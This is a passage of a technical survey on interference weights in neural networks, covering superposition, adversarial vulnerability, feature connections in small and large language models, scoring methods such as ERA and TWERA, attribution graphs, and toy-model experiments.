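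Olah and colleagues suggest that the importance of interference weights depends on the purpose of the analysis. These weights may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, so robustness researchers have to consider them. Alignment researchers, who study whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, may be able to concentrate on functional weights. The reasoning seems to be that training did not select interference weights for their effects, so any goal the model has learned should depend mainly on functional weights.

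Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that interference weights can be ignored for alignment, or at least that they matter much less than functional ones, but they are not fully convinced and call for serious scrutiny of the question. They also suggest that whether global circuit analysis is possible may depend on the answer.

The link to adversarial examples has more experimental support. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes to pick the class with the most evidence. In the ideal circuit, evidence for a class affects only that class's score, so an attacker trying to change the answer from class A to class B would gain nothing by altering the evidence for any other class.

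In the compressed network, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to

(its virtual weight to B) − (its virtual weight to A)

In these networks, inputs for unrelated classes have nonzero weights to both scores. These weights serve no purpose in the task, but the attack exploits them by slightly changing many of these inputs at once. A standard search for adversarial examples found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

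The same experiments help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starting values arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then attacked image classifiers. They compared each attack's effect on the class scores with the effect predicted from overlaps in the final layer, excluding the original and target classes. When ten classes shared two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16 but attacks still succeeded, so overlap in the final layer cannot be the whole explanation, though superposition in earlier layers might contribute. Strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 even without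 a deliberate bottleneck, because it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks and whether training against those attacks changes superposition. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied the sparsity of the features. As in earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. It also made the networks more robust than the reduction alone would predict, so the pattern of overlaps between features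 may matter as well as the amount.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, an image classifier, is less direct. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the network more accurately at the same sparsity, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Adversarial inputs gave mixed results. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one raised it only to 128.

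Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training for robustness can also increase superposition. They estimated a network's effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across the features of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training increased this number and improved robustness on simple tasks with ample capacity, but it reduced the number on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The ResNet18 result may belong with the harder tasks, since those networks classified images from ImageNet, a large and varied collection. The amount of superposition is therefore a poor guide to robustness by itself, because a network could add features and still reduce the overlaps that an attacker can use.

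None of these experiments tests the proposal about alignment. The ablation definition averages over a body of text, so a circuit that acts only on very rare inputs may have almost no measurable effect on the loss. Ablation could then class the circuit's weights as irrelevant, and a filtered description would omit them even if they controlled behaviour that developers wanted to prevent. Robustness and alignment also overlap when an adversarial input can make a model act against its developers' aims.

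## Signs of interference in the features of trained models

Researchers suspected that trained language models contain interference weights well before anyone ablated one in a transformer, because when they listed a feature's connections, only some made sense. Much of this early evidence comes from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. Olah and colleagues say that much of their thinking about interference weights began with those observations.

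### Logit weights in a one-layer model

The model has a residual stream with 128 dimensions and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and did most of their analysis with a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features.

Apart from normalisation, only linear steps follow the MLP layer in this model. A feature's effect on the prediction therefore comes down to one number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit weight. With feature i's direction dᵢ written as a row of 512 numbers, the full list of its logit weights is

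dᵢ W_down P L W_unembed

W_down maps the feature from the neurons into the residual stream. P subtracts the mean and L rescales each dimension to approximate the normalisation, and W_unembed converts the result into logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shifted each feature's weights to make their median zero.

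Olah and colleagues expect these weights to contain interference because the path compresses the 4,096 features into 512 neurons and then into 128 dimensions.

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. In a histogram of its logit weights, most tokens form a large hump around zero. A much smaller group far to the right consists of Arabic characters and the byte tokens that help spell them. A feature for Hebrew has a similar second group. The autoencoder was trained only on MLP activations, not on logits, so the match between the tokens that activate these features and the tokens they promote must come from the model.

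Bricken and colleagues also removed the whole Arabic feature and checked how the model's predictions changed. In one short Arabic passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. This result confirms that the feature's large weights matter. But removing a feature removes all its connections at once, so the experiment does not test the weights in the central hump individually.

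The groups in the histogram are less clearly separated for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The second group consists of tokens typical of base64, but it overlaps the central hump. Bricken and colleagues attribute the hump mainly to interference, although tokens on its right side tend to be somewhat plausible in base64. The token "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also a common abbreviation for French. The model may already give "fr" a fairly high probability for other reasons, so a modest weight from the base64 feature could be correct.

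Olah and colleagues consider this overlap a critical part of the problem, because without it researchers could ignore small weights. They later reproduced both kinds of histogram in toy models. In the histograms from the language model, however, the colours show how well each token fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature, not whether the weight raises or lowers the loss.

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic, Hebrew and base64 features because they are easy to check. For a broader test, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each feature from the text that activates it, then use the explanation to judge whether the feature promotes a given token. Half the tokens were among those the feature promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The largest positive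 weights therefore often fit a feature's meaning, but wrong answers could come from either interference among the top tokens or a poor explanation, and the test can't distinguish the two.

### Matching features in two models

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same settings and data but a different random seed, and fitted a dictionary to it in the same way. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across about 41 million tokens. The closest matches for the Arabic, Hebrew and base64 features had correlations of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.85.

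The two Arabic features are active on nearly the same text, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. In a scatter plot of each token's weights in the two models, the Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, where both weights are large. Nearly all the other tokens form a round cloud in the centre, where a token's weight in one model barely predicts its weight in the other. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the cloud is interference, and that its weights would ideally be zero but superposition prevents this.

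A low correlation is compatible with close agreement on the weights that matter. Suppose that 1% of tokens have the same large weight in both models, and that every weight also includes independent noise. If the large weight is 5.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation across the vocabulary is

(0.01 × 0.99 × 5.5²) / (0.01 × 0.99 × 5.5² + 1) ≈ 0.23

These proportions are invented, but they show that a small group of shared weights can coexist with a low overall correlation.

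The most extreme case is a pair of features, one from each of two models, that respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citation keys such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop, which comes next in these keys, has a large weight in both models. One token barely affects a correlation over the whole vocabulary, so the other tokens determine its sign. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the feature's effect on those tokens may not matter, because the direct path, attention and other features already make them implausible.

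To see whether this kind of disagreement affects predictions, they multiplied each feature's activation on a token by its logit weight to the token that actually came next, which leaves out weights to tokens that never follow. Pairs of features with similar activations usually had similar products. Similar activations alone would not guarantee this, because the products would be roughly uncorrelated if the weights to the following tokens were unrelated and as often negative as positive. The weights that affect predictions on real text therefore seem to be similar in the two models, and the differences seem to be mainly in the other weights.

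Part of the disagreement could also arise because the matched features are not quite the same. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues suggest that matches may be poor because the models learned different features or because the dictionaries divided the same features differently.

Base64 features show how such a division can change the weights. A dictionary with 512 features has one base64 feature, while one with 4,096 has three, including one that responds mainly to letters and another that responds mainly to digits. These two promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower weights to digits. If the dictionaries for two models split base64 differently, the features' logit weights would differ even without interference. This explanation is less convincing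 for the "pone" features because their activations are almost identical.

Two models can also divide the same computation differently. Each logit is a sum of several contributions, so one model might suppress an unlikely token through a feature and the other through the direct path. The feature's weight would then be useful in the first model but have no counterpart in the second.

Finding the same connection in two models does not prove that it is useful either. In the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, strongly correlated data led networks with different random starting values to nearly the same arrangement of features, and models with the same arrangement can also have the same interference.

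### Reading connections in larger models

Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features in two larger models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is therefore a dot product with a sum:

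w(s → t) = eₜ · (sum of the vectors that s writes before t reads)

One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Some of its strongest connections make sense, such as those to another feature that promotes game names and to one for ultimate frisbee. Many others are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the global connections they examined hard to understand.

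They had more success with addition. They gave the models all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Features that detect one of the numbers feed features for a particular combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed features for the answer. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

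There is a mathematical reason for the intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active above a threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on both sums that equal 5, it must also be active on at least one of the others. A feature for "the answer is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers in this way, and something like the combination features must be computed first.

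Experiments on 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, with the correct tens digit but the final digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92. They caution against reading too much into the exact answers, and note that this type of experiment almost guarantees the expected effect of one feature on the next, so only the effects further along provide a real test.

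Restricting the analysis to addition made the task much easier. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, but an interactive map of the model's addition features covers only 2,931. This cuts the number of pairs from 100 trillion to about 8.6 million and leaves out most of the unrelated features that could add confusing connections. The researchers could also plot each feature's activity on every problem, which describes the feature completely within this domain, whereas no such description is available for a feature that responds to ordinary prose.

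Another success, outside arithmetic, comes from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reports that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for various specific categories of harm.

Ameisen and colleagues write that most other connections were hard to read, probably in part because of interference between the millions of features that share the residual stream.

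The other reason is that these virtual weights leave out attention. They cover only the direct path through the residual stream, so they omit all influence between features at different tokens. Researchers could compute a separate set of weights for each attention head, but they would also need to know which tokens each head attends to and when. Even then, the calculation would miss effects that pass through several heads in turn.

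The two problems are hard to tell apart by inspection. In the newline feature described in the previous section, the direct weight from position was misleading because an opposing effect through attention nearly cancelled it. A strange connection in a larger model could likewise be part of a sensible computation whose other part is missing from the list.

### Judging a connection by whether it makes sense

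A connection that looks senseless may make sense in a way the researcher has missed. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* raises this possibility about the odd connections in its model before measuring their effects.

The base64 feature for digits correctly has low weights to digits, although these look like a mistake because digits are common in base64. The tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, would merge two adjacent digits into a single token, so the token after a single-digit token won't start with another digit. The connection from "pone" to a full stop also looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the citation keys. Bricken and colleagues found these explanations by studying the text and the tokenizer, which would be difficult to do for millions of connections.

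Feature labels can also be wrong. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. A wrong label can make interference look functional or, just as easily, make a functional weight look like interference.

A connection that looks sensible may also have little effect. Bricken and colleagues note that a feature might be active only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, so even a large weight would hardly change the prediction. Their ablations suggest that this was not a problem for the features they studied in detail.

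Interference can look meaningful when related features overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar effects tend to have similar directions, as the base64 features do. Leakage between these features would mostly promote tokens that suit both. Some of the plausible tokens on the right side of the base64 hump could be there for this reason, and the histogram alone can't show which.

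## Ranking connections by how features activate together

Judging connections by eye is unreliable, and ablating them one at a time would take too long in a large model. A dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, so a test that took a millisecond per pair would run for about 3,000 years. Only pairs that run from an earlier layer to a later one can have a direct connection, but excluding the rest would still leave roughly half the total. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and so nine times as many pairs.

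Olah and colleagues therefore consider scores that take little compute and might predict the result of an ablation. The simplest is the size of the virtual weight. Another is co-activation frequency, or how often the two features are active on the same token, since a connection that is used often seems more likely to be functional. The other two, expected attribution and target-weighted attribution, combine the weight with the strength of the activations.

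Measuring co-activation takes little compute because most features are inactive on any given token. In the ten-million-feature dictionary for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active per token, which makes about 3,800 pairs. A single pass over a body of text only has to update running totals for the pairs active on each token.

### Expected residual attribution

On a single token, an upstream feature s with activation aₛ contributes aₛ × w(s → t) to the input of a downstream feature t, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived. Averaging this contribution over many tokens, and counting only those on which t is active, gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

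ERA(s → t) = w(s → t) × E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when t is active and 0 otherwise. Tokens where t is inactive count as zero, on the reasoning that a contribution has no further effect if t stays inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues adopted this average from Dunefsky and colleagues and introduced a variant, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

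TWERA(s → t) = w(s → t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active.

Suppose a target feature responds to cricket, the sport. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, it is active with strength 4 on ten tokens and with strength 1 on another ten, so E[aₜ] is 0.05. Three invented sources connect to it:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
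|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.9 | Strength 2 on 30 tokens, never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Match reports | 0.2 | Strength 3 on the ten tokens where the target has strength 4 | 0.006 | 0.48 |
| Insects | −0.8 | Strength 2 on 40 tokens, silencing the target each time | 0 | 0 |

For match reports, the average in the ERA formula is 10 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.03, and multiplying by the weight of 0.2 gives 0.006. For TWERA, E[aₛaₜ] is 10 × 3 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.12. Dividing by 0.05 gives 2.4, and multiplying by the weight gives 0.48. Both scores rank match reports first, although ranking by weight alone would put chemistry first.

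If the match-report feature were active on the ten weaker tokens instead, its ERA would still be 0.006 but its TWERA would fall to 0.12. ERA also tends to be higher for targets that are active more often, because it averages over all tokens. This affects comparisons between connections to different targets, but not the ranking of inputs to one target.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that promotes the names of games, whose largest virtual weights were mostly hard to interpret. Sorting by TWERA kept the sensible connections to another game-name feature and to ultimate frisbee, removed many unrelated ones, and ranked other sensible ones higher. However, this example covers only one feature, and the researchers judged the result by whether the connections looked meaningful, a criterion that can mislead, as shown in the previous section.

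They also found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. TWERA therefore substantially changes which connections look important, in addition to removing large interference weights. Some of this change may be a useful correction, because a virtual weight depends on how the source feature is scaled and the two scores do not. A small weight from a feature with large activations can still affect the target significantly.

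In other cases, a high score may come mostly from the activations. A source that is active on nearly every token will be active alongside almost any target. If its strength hardly varies, it adds about the same amount to the target's input every time, which shifts the target's threshold without providing any information about the text. Features that respond to related text may also have an accidental overlap, which co-activation will not filter out.

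ERA and TWERA leave out attention, just like the virtual weights they rescale, so they can't be used to detect when two paths cancel, as happened with the newline feature.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats both scores as approximations of a weight's effectiveness, assuming that large effects inside the model carry through to its output. Neither score measures whether the effect improves the model's predictions. The paper replaces them with Fisher effectiveness, which estimates the change in the output. Olah and colleagues compare the scores that take little compute with known answers in toy models.

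### Connections that are never in use

To find out how many virtual weights are ever in use, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition problems and appeared in attribution graphs, spread evenly across the layers of the 18-layer model. They calculated every virtual weight into and out of these features, then checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

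The smallest weights very often connected features that were never active together. In many of the size ranges, fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. This is weak evidence of interference because most pairs in a large dictionary have little chance to co-occur. At 3,800 active pairs per token, 150 million tokens contain about 570 billion co-occurrences. Even if no pair occurred twice, these would cover only about 1% of the 50 trillion possible pairs in a ten-million-feature dictionary.

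The large positive weights are more informative. Even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. If each of the 1,000 features connects to about ten million others, that range contains about 10,000 weights, so the finding does not depend on a few odd cases. An ideal model would not need such strong connections between features that never occur together.

An unused positive weight can't have directly changed the target's activation anywhere in the sample. The target was inactive whenever the source was active, and removing the weight would only have lowered the target's input, so the target would have stayed inactive.

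Ameisen and colleagues say the result suggests interference but is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which some of these connections matter. For example, if two features are active together on one token in a billion, there is about an 86% chance that a sample of 150 million tokens contains no such token, so a circuit for a rare situation could look unused.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the unused connections as observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix it cites reports them for the 18-layer research model. The measurement is therefore not direct evidence of how common these connections are in Haiku.

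### Why successful inhibition scores zero

In the cricket example, the insect feature has the same score as the chemistry feature, although the insect feature does something useful. Suppose the word "cricket" appears in a passage about insects, and other features contribute 1.2 to the target's input. The insect feature contributes 2 × −0.8 = −1.6, which brings the total to −0.4, so the target stays inactive. Without the connection, the target would activate with strength 1.2, and the model might predict words about the sport.

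Both scores are zero because the two features are never active together. If the inhibition failed on four of the 40 tokens, ERA would be −0.8 × (4 × 2 / 1,000) = −0.0064, which is larger in magnitude than the score for match reports. The connection would then rank first among the three, although it would suppress its target feature less reliably.

In the sample from the 18-layer model, large negative weights were also much less common among pairs of features that were ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would be expected even without interference, because a strong negative weight can prevent its target from ever being active at the same time as its source. If two features connected by a negative weight are never active together, the weight may therefore be irrelevant or completely effective, and co-activation can't be used to tell which. They regard this as a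 deep challenge for global circuit analysis.

A counterfactual score avoids the problem by asking what the target's activation would be without the weight. If x is the target's input and f is the function that applies its threshold, the effect of the connection on one token is

f(x) − f(x − aₛw)

For the insect feature, this is f(−0.4) − f(1.2) = 0 − 1.2 = −1.2. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this calculation for weights from tokens to features.

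The same calculation corrects ERA's overestimate of positive weights near the threshold. If a target with a plain ReLU has a total input of 0.1, and one source contributes 0.6 to that total, ERA attributes 0.6 to the source. Removing the weight would lower the target's activation by only 0.1, because the activation can't fall below zero.

The counterfactual score takes more computation because it no longer separates into a fixed weight and an average over activations, and because it has to include inactive target features. With 88 active features and a dictionary of ten million, that means checking hundreds of millions of pairs for every token, compared with about 3,800 for co-activation. This is manageable in a one-layer model with 4,096 transcoder features, but in a large model it loses much of the computational saving that makes the faster scores attractive.

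### Attribution graphs as a way around the problem

Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. Each connection in an attribution graph is one feature's contribution to another on a single prompt, including through attention, and the graph leaves out inactive features. The chemistry feature is never active alongside the cricket feature, so the weight of 0.9 between them can't appear in a graph for a match report.

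This leaves far fewer connections to examine. At 88 active features per token, a ten-token prompt activates fewer than 900 of the ten million features in the dictionary. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues report that a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the inputs to each feature so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled connections, and a feature's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

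The default settings keep the features that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. Pruning typically reduces the number of features by a factor of ten and connections by a factor of 500. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the pruned graph has 55 nodes.

Interference can still appear in the graph if both features are active on the prompt. This is appropriate when explaining one output, since an interference weight may have contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature and measuring the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence calculated from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others on a given prompt.

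However, each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had divided the idea of saying "during" among several more specific features. Graphs for prompts that lead to the same word can therefore contain different features, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same. Averaging over many prompts, on the other hand, doesn't show how important a connection is on any one of them, as Dunefsky and colleagues note.

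Standard attribution graphs also miss successful inhibition, because they leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which a standard graph doesn't show.

Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. They included features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This method requires a researcher to suspect what is missing and write a suitable comparison. They suggest a more automatic method could look for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation.

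### Reading features from their weights with WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (*Circuit Insights*, 2025) object that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation and can differ greatly from the original weights. Suppose a target feature is equally active on legal and medical text, while a source feature is active only on the legal text. If legal text accounts for half of the target's activity in one dataset and a tenth in another, TWERA is five times as large in the first, even though the weight between the features is the same.

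Whether relying on data is a flaw depends on the purpose. Under the ablation definition, the data also determines whether a weight counts as functional, so a score that approximates this definition has to depend on data. But a score measured on ordinary text could be misleading about a specialised domain. Virtual weights are also appealing for global analysis because they describe the model's parameters alone, and a score that relies on data no longer does.

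Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features without a dataset. They assume that a weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For each feature, WeightLens calculates the direct weight from every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers as candidates. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 small, and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

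The method then looks for earlier features with unusually large weights (using a cutoff of 3 standard deviations) to the feature being described, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the candidates. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It works from the first layer to the last, so later descriptions can build on earlier ones that have passed this check.

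The final check is necessary because chance alone can produce outliers. If the weights were normally distributed, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer of the Gemma transcoders would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. A feature in layer 20 would then have more than 400 candidates by chance.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all", but its largest weights from tokens come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activates the feature, so they fail the check. The feature also has two strong connections from earlier features, and these also appear in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". One of those earlier features responds directly to "all". In this case, weights between features were a better guide than weights from tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues had more success reading token weights directly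 in GPT-2 small, as with the feature for Polish surnames.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. For about 250 Gemma features per layer, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with ones that language models wrote from text that activates each feature. The WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher on whether text written to match the description activated the feature, and on whether the feature responded more strongly to matching text than to other text. They scored lower on whether the feature was active only on matching text, probably because many features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't capture.

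These results show that large weights contain useful information once a further test removes the accidental ones. The results concern descriptions of features and don't show which connections help the model's predictions.

The check may also reject real connections. One Gemma feature activates on Python code that uses matplotlib, a library for drawing plots. It receives a strong connection from a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted", which seems reasonable. But those words don't activate the matplotlib feature on their own, so WeightLens discards them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature. Few features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama have validated descriptions, and in layer 12 of Gemma most respond only to very specific contexts.

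Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second, data-based method, CircuitLens, for such features. It samples 100 texts that activate a feature and identifies the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation. After discarding contributors that appear in too few texts, it groups the texts by the contributors they share. Features in layer 7 of Gemma averaged 4.5 groups, which suggests that several different circuits can activate the same feature. The analysis takes about eight hours on one A100 GPU for 1,000 features. At that rate, a dictionary of ten million features would take about 80,000 GPU-hours.

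## Toy models in which the true connections are known

A score such as ERA is useful only if it ranks functional weights above interference weights, and nobody has a list of a language model's functional weights to check it against. Olah and colleagues therefore chose a circuit themselves, trained a small network to imitate it with too few dimensions, and examined the resulting virtual weights. They ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's early experiments shared at a lab meeting.

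### An identity circuit in 20 dimensions

The first toy model is a larger version of the pentagon network. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions with a matrix W, then recovers them with the transpose of the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is active on 2% of examples, so on average two are active at once. The product U = WᵀW contains all 10,000 virtual weights, although W has only 2,000 entries. The ideal circuit is again the identity, so it includes only the 100 diagonal weights of U.

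The 100 diagonal weights should be easy to find. For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the squares of the other 9,900 weights add up to at least 100 × (100 − 20)/20 = 400. If training came close to this minimum, a typical spurious weight would be about 0.2, compared with 1 on the diagonal.

Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from a language model. They drew a histogram of all the weights, coloured by how much ablating each one raised the loss. It resembles Bricken and colleagues' histogram for the Hebrew feature, with a hump around zero and a small group far to the right. Here, however, the colours show each weight's measured effect on the loss, so the hump can be identified as interference.

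A second network, trained from different starting weights on different random data, also reproduced the scatter plot. The functional weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When Bricken and colleagues compared two language models, some of the disagreement could have come from imperfectly matched features. This can't happen in the toy networks, because feature 17, for example, is the same feature in both. Weight superposition alone can therefore produce the pattern, although this doesn't prove it did so in the language models.

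After full training, the functional weights agreed perfectly between the two networks. The interference weights still disagreed, but they became more structured. In similar networks whose features were active on 25% of examples, the features settled into pentagons, so the histogram showed a pentagon's particular overlaps instead of a smooth hump. The resemblance to language models therefore depends partly on when training stops.

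### Features that never occur together

The features in this first model are independent, but some features of real text often occur together and others almost never do. Olah and colleagues trained a variant with two sets of 100 features. Each example has two active features from the same set, with random strengths between 0 and 1. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative.

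The ReLU probably explains the difference. Suppose feature A has a weight of −0.9 to feature B. If they belong to different sets, B should be zero whenever A is active, and the ReLU turns the negative contribution into zero. If they belong to the same set, the weight can erase B when both are active, so training should discourage it.

For Ameisen and colleagues, negative weights between features that are never active together were ambiguous, because such a weight could be suppressing its target or doing nothing. The ideal circuit in the toy model contains no suppression, yet large negative weights appeared. Some may still lower the loss by cancelling positive leakage from the other active feature, but their size alone is not evidence that the circuit requires them.

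### A circuit with strong and weak connections

The identity circuit makes the problem look too easy. To reproduce the overlap seen in the base64 histogram, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a circuit whose connections vary in strength:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

A is a table of randomly chosen ideal weights, and v is −0.1 for every output. Because A need not be symmetric, the network now uses separate matrices to compress and to recover:

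y′ = ReLU(W_up W_down x + b)

The plotted run has 128 features in 16 dimensions, and each feature is active on 30% of examples. The ideal circuit, A, consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 (0.5 in the general recipe) and has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The ideal circuit therefore has about 205 connections, while the network has 16,384 virtual weights built from 4,096 matrix entries.

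Functional and interference weights overlap in size because many of the ideal weights are small and compression shrinks them further. In a simplified case where W_down is random and there is no ReLU, the 128 weights into each output have to be a combination of the 16 rows of W_down, so the best network keeps on average 16/128, or an eighth, of each ideal weight. An ideal weight of 1 becomes 0.125 and changes a typical other weight to the same output by about 0.03.

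The largest of those 127 other weights is likely to be about 0.08. A real connection would need an ideal strength of more than 0.6 to exceed that, and more than half of the real connections are weaker. The trained network has a ReLU, so its exact numbers will differ, but Olah and colleagues also mention shrinkage when they compare its weights with the ideal ones.

Each example also has more interference. About 38 input features are active at once, compared with two in the first model, so small amounts of interference from many features can add up.

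Suitable settings were hard to find. In some configurations, both training runs reached the same arrangement of features, so even their interference weights matched. The block structure helped to avoid this. In other configurations, each run represented some connections fully and others not at all, and the two runs represented opposite sets. Olah and colleagues found no settings that kept the realistic pattern through full training, so this model too resembles a language model only before it converges.

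### Testing the four scores

To test the scores, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as functional if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. This is the ablation definition with a small margin to exclude weights with negligible benefit. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later reported that, in this work, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the network was trained to implement. In this setting, largely the same weights are therefore functional under the ablation and ideal-model definitions.

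The scores compared are the virtual weight's size, ERA, TWERA and co-activation frequency, with the measured ablation effect as an ideal baseline. Each score ranks all the weights, and a researcher keeps those above a cutoff. Precision is the share of kept weights that are functional, and recall is the share of functional weights that are kept. A low cutoff usually gives high recall and poor precision, so the comparison covers every cutoff.

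The two toy circuits differ in how well co-activation identifies true connections. In the identity circuit, a feature and its output are active together on about 2% of examples, compared with 0.04% for two unrelated features, so frequency alone would easily separate connected pairs from unrelated ones.

In the second circuit, an output whose only real input has a weight of 0.5 is active when that input exceeds 0.2, which happens on 24% of examples. An unrelated input is active at the same time on about 7%. An output with three real inputs of weight 0.9 is active on about 61% of examples, so an unrelated input is active with it on 18%. If an output's only real input has a weight of 0.15, the two are active together on 10%. Ranking connections by how often both ends are active would therefore put an unrelated connection to an often active output above a real connection to a rarely active one.

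ERA and TWERA do better on the output with one real input of 0.5. ERA's multiplier for the real weight is four times its multiplier for an unrelated weight, and TWERA's is about five times. These figures assume that the outputs follow the ideal circuit exactly. In the trained network, interference can switch an output on by mistake, which increases the importance that both scores assign to the interfering connection.

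Olah and colleagues soon questioned whether recall was the right measure. It counts every functional weight equally, although losing an important one is much worse than losing a marginal one. They replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the individual ablation effects of the weights kept, and found the results much more promising.

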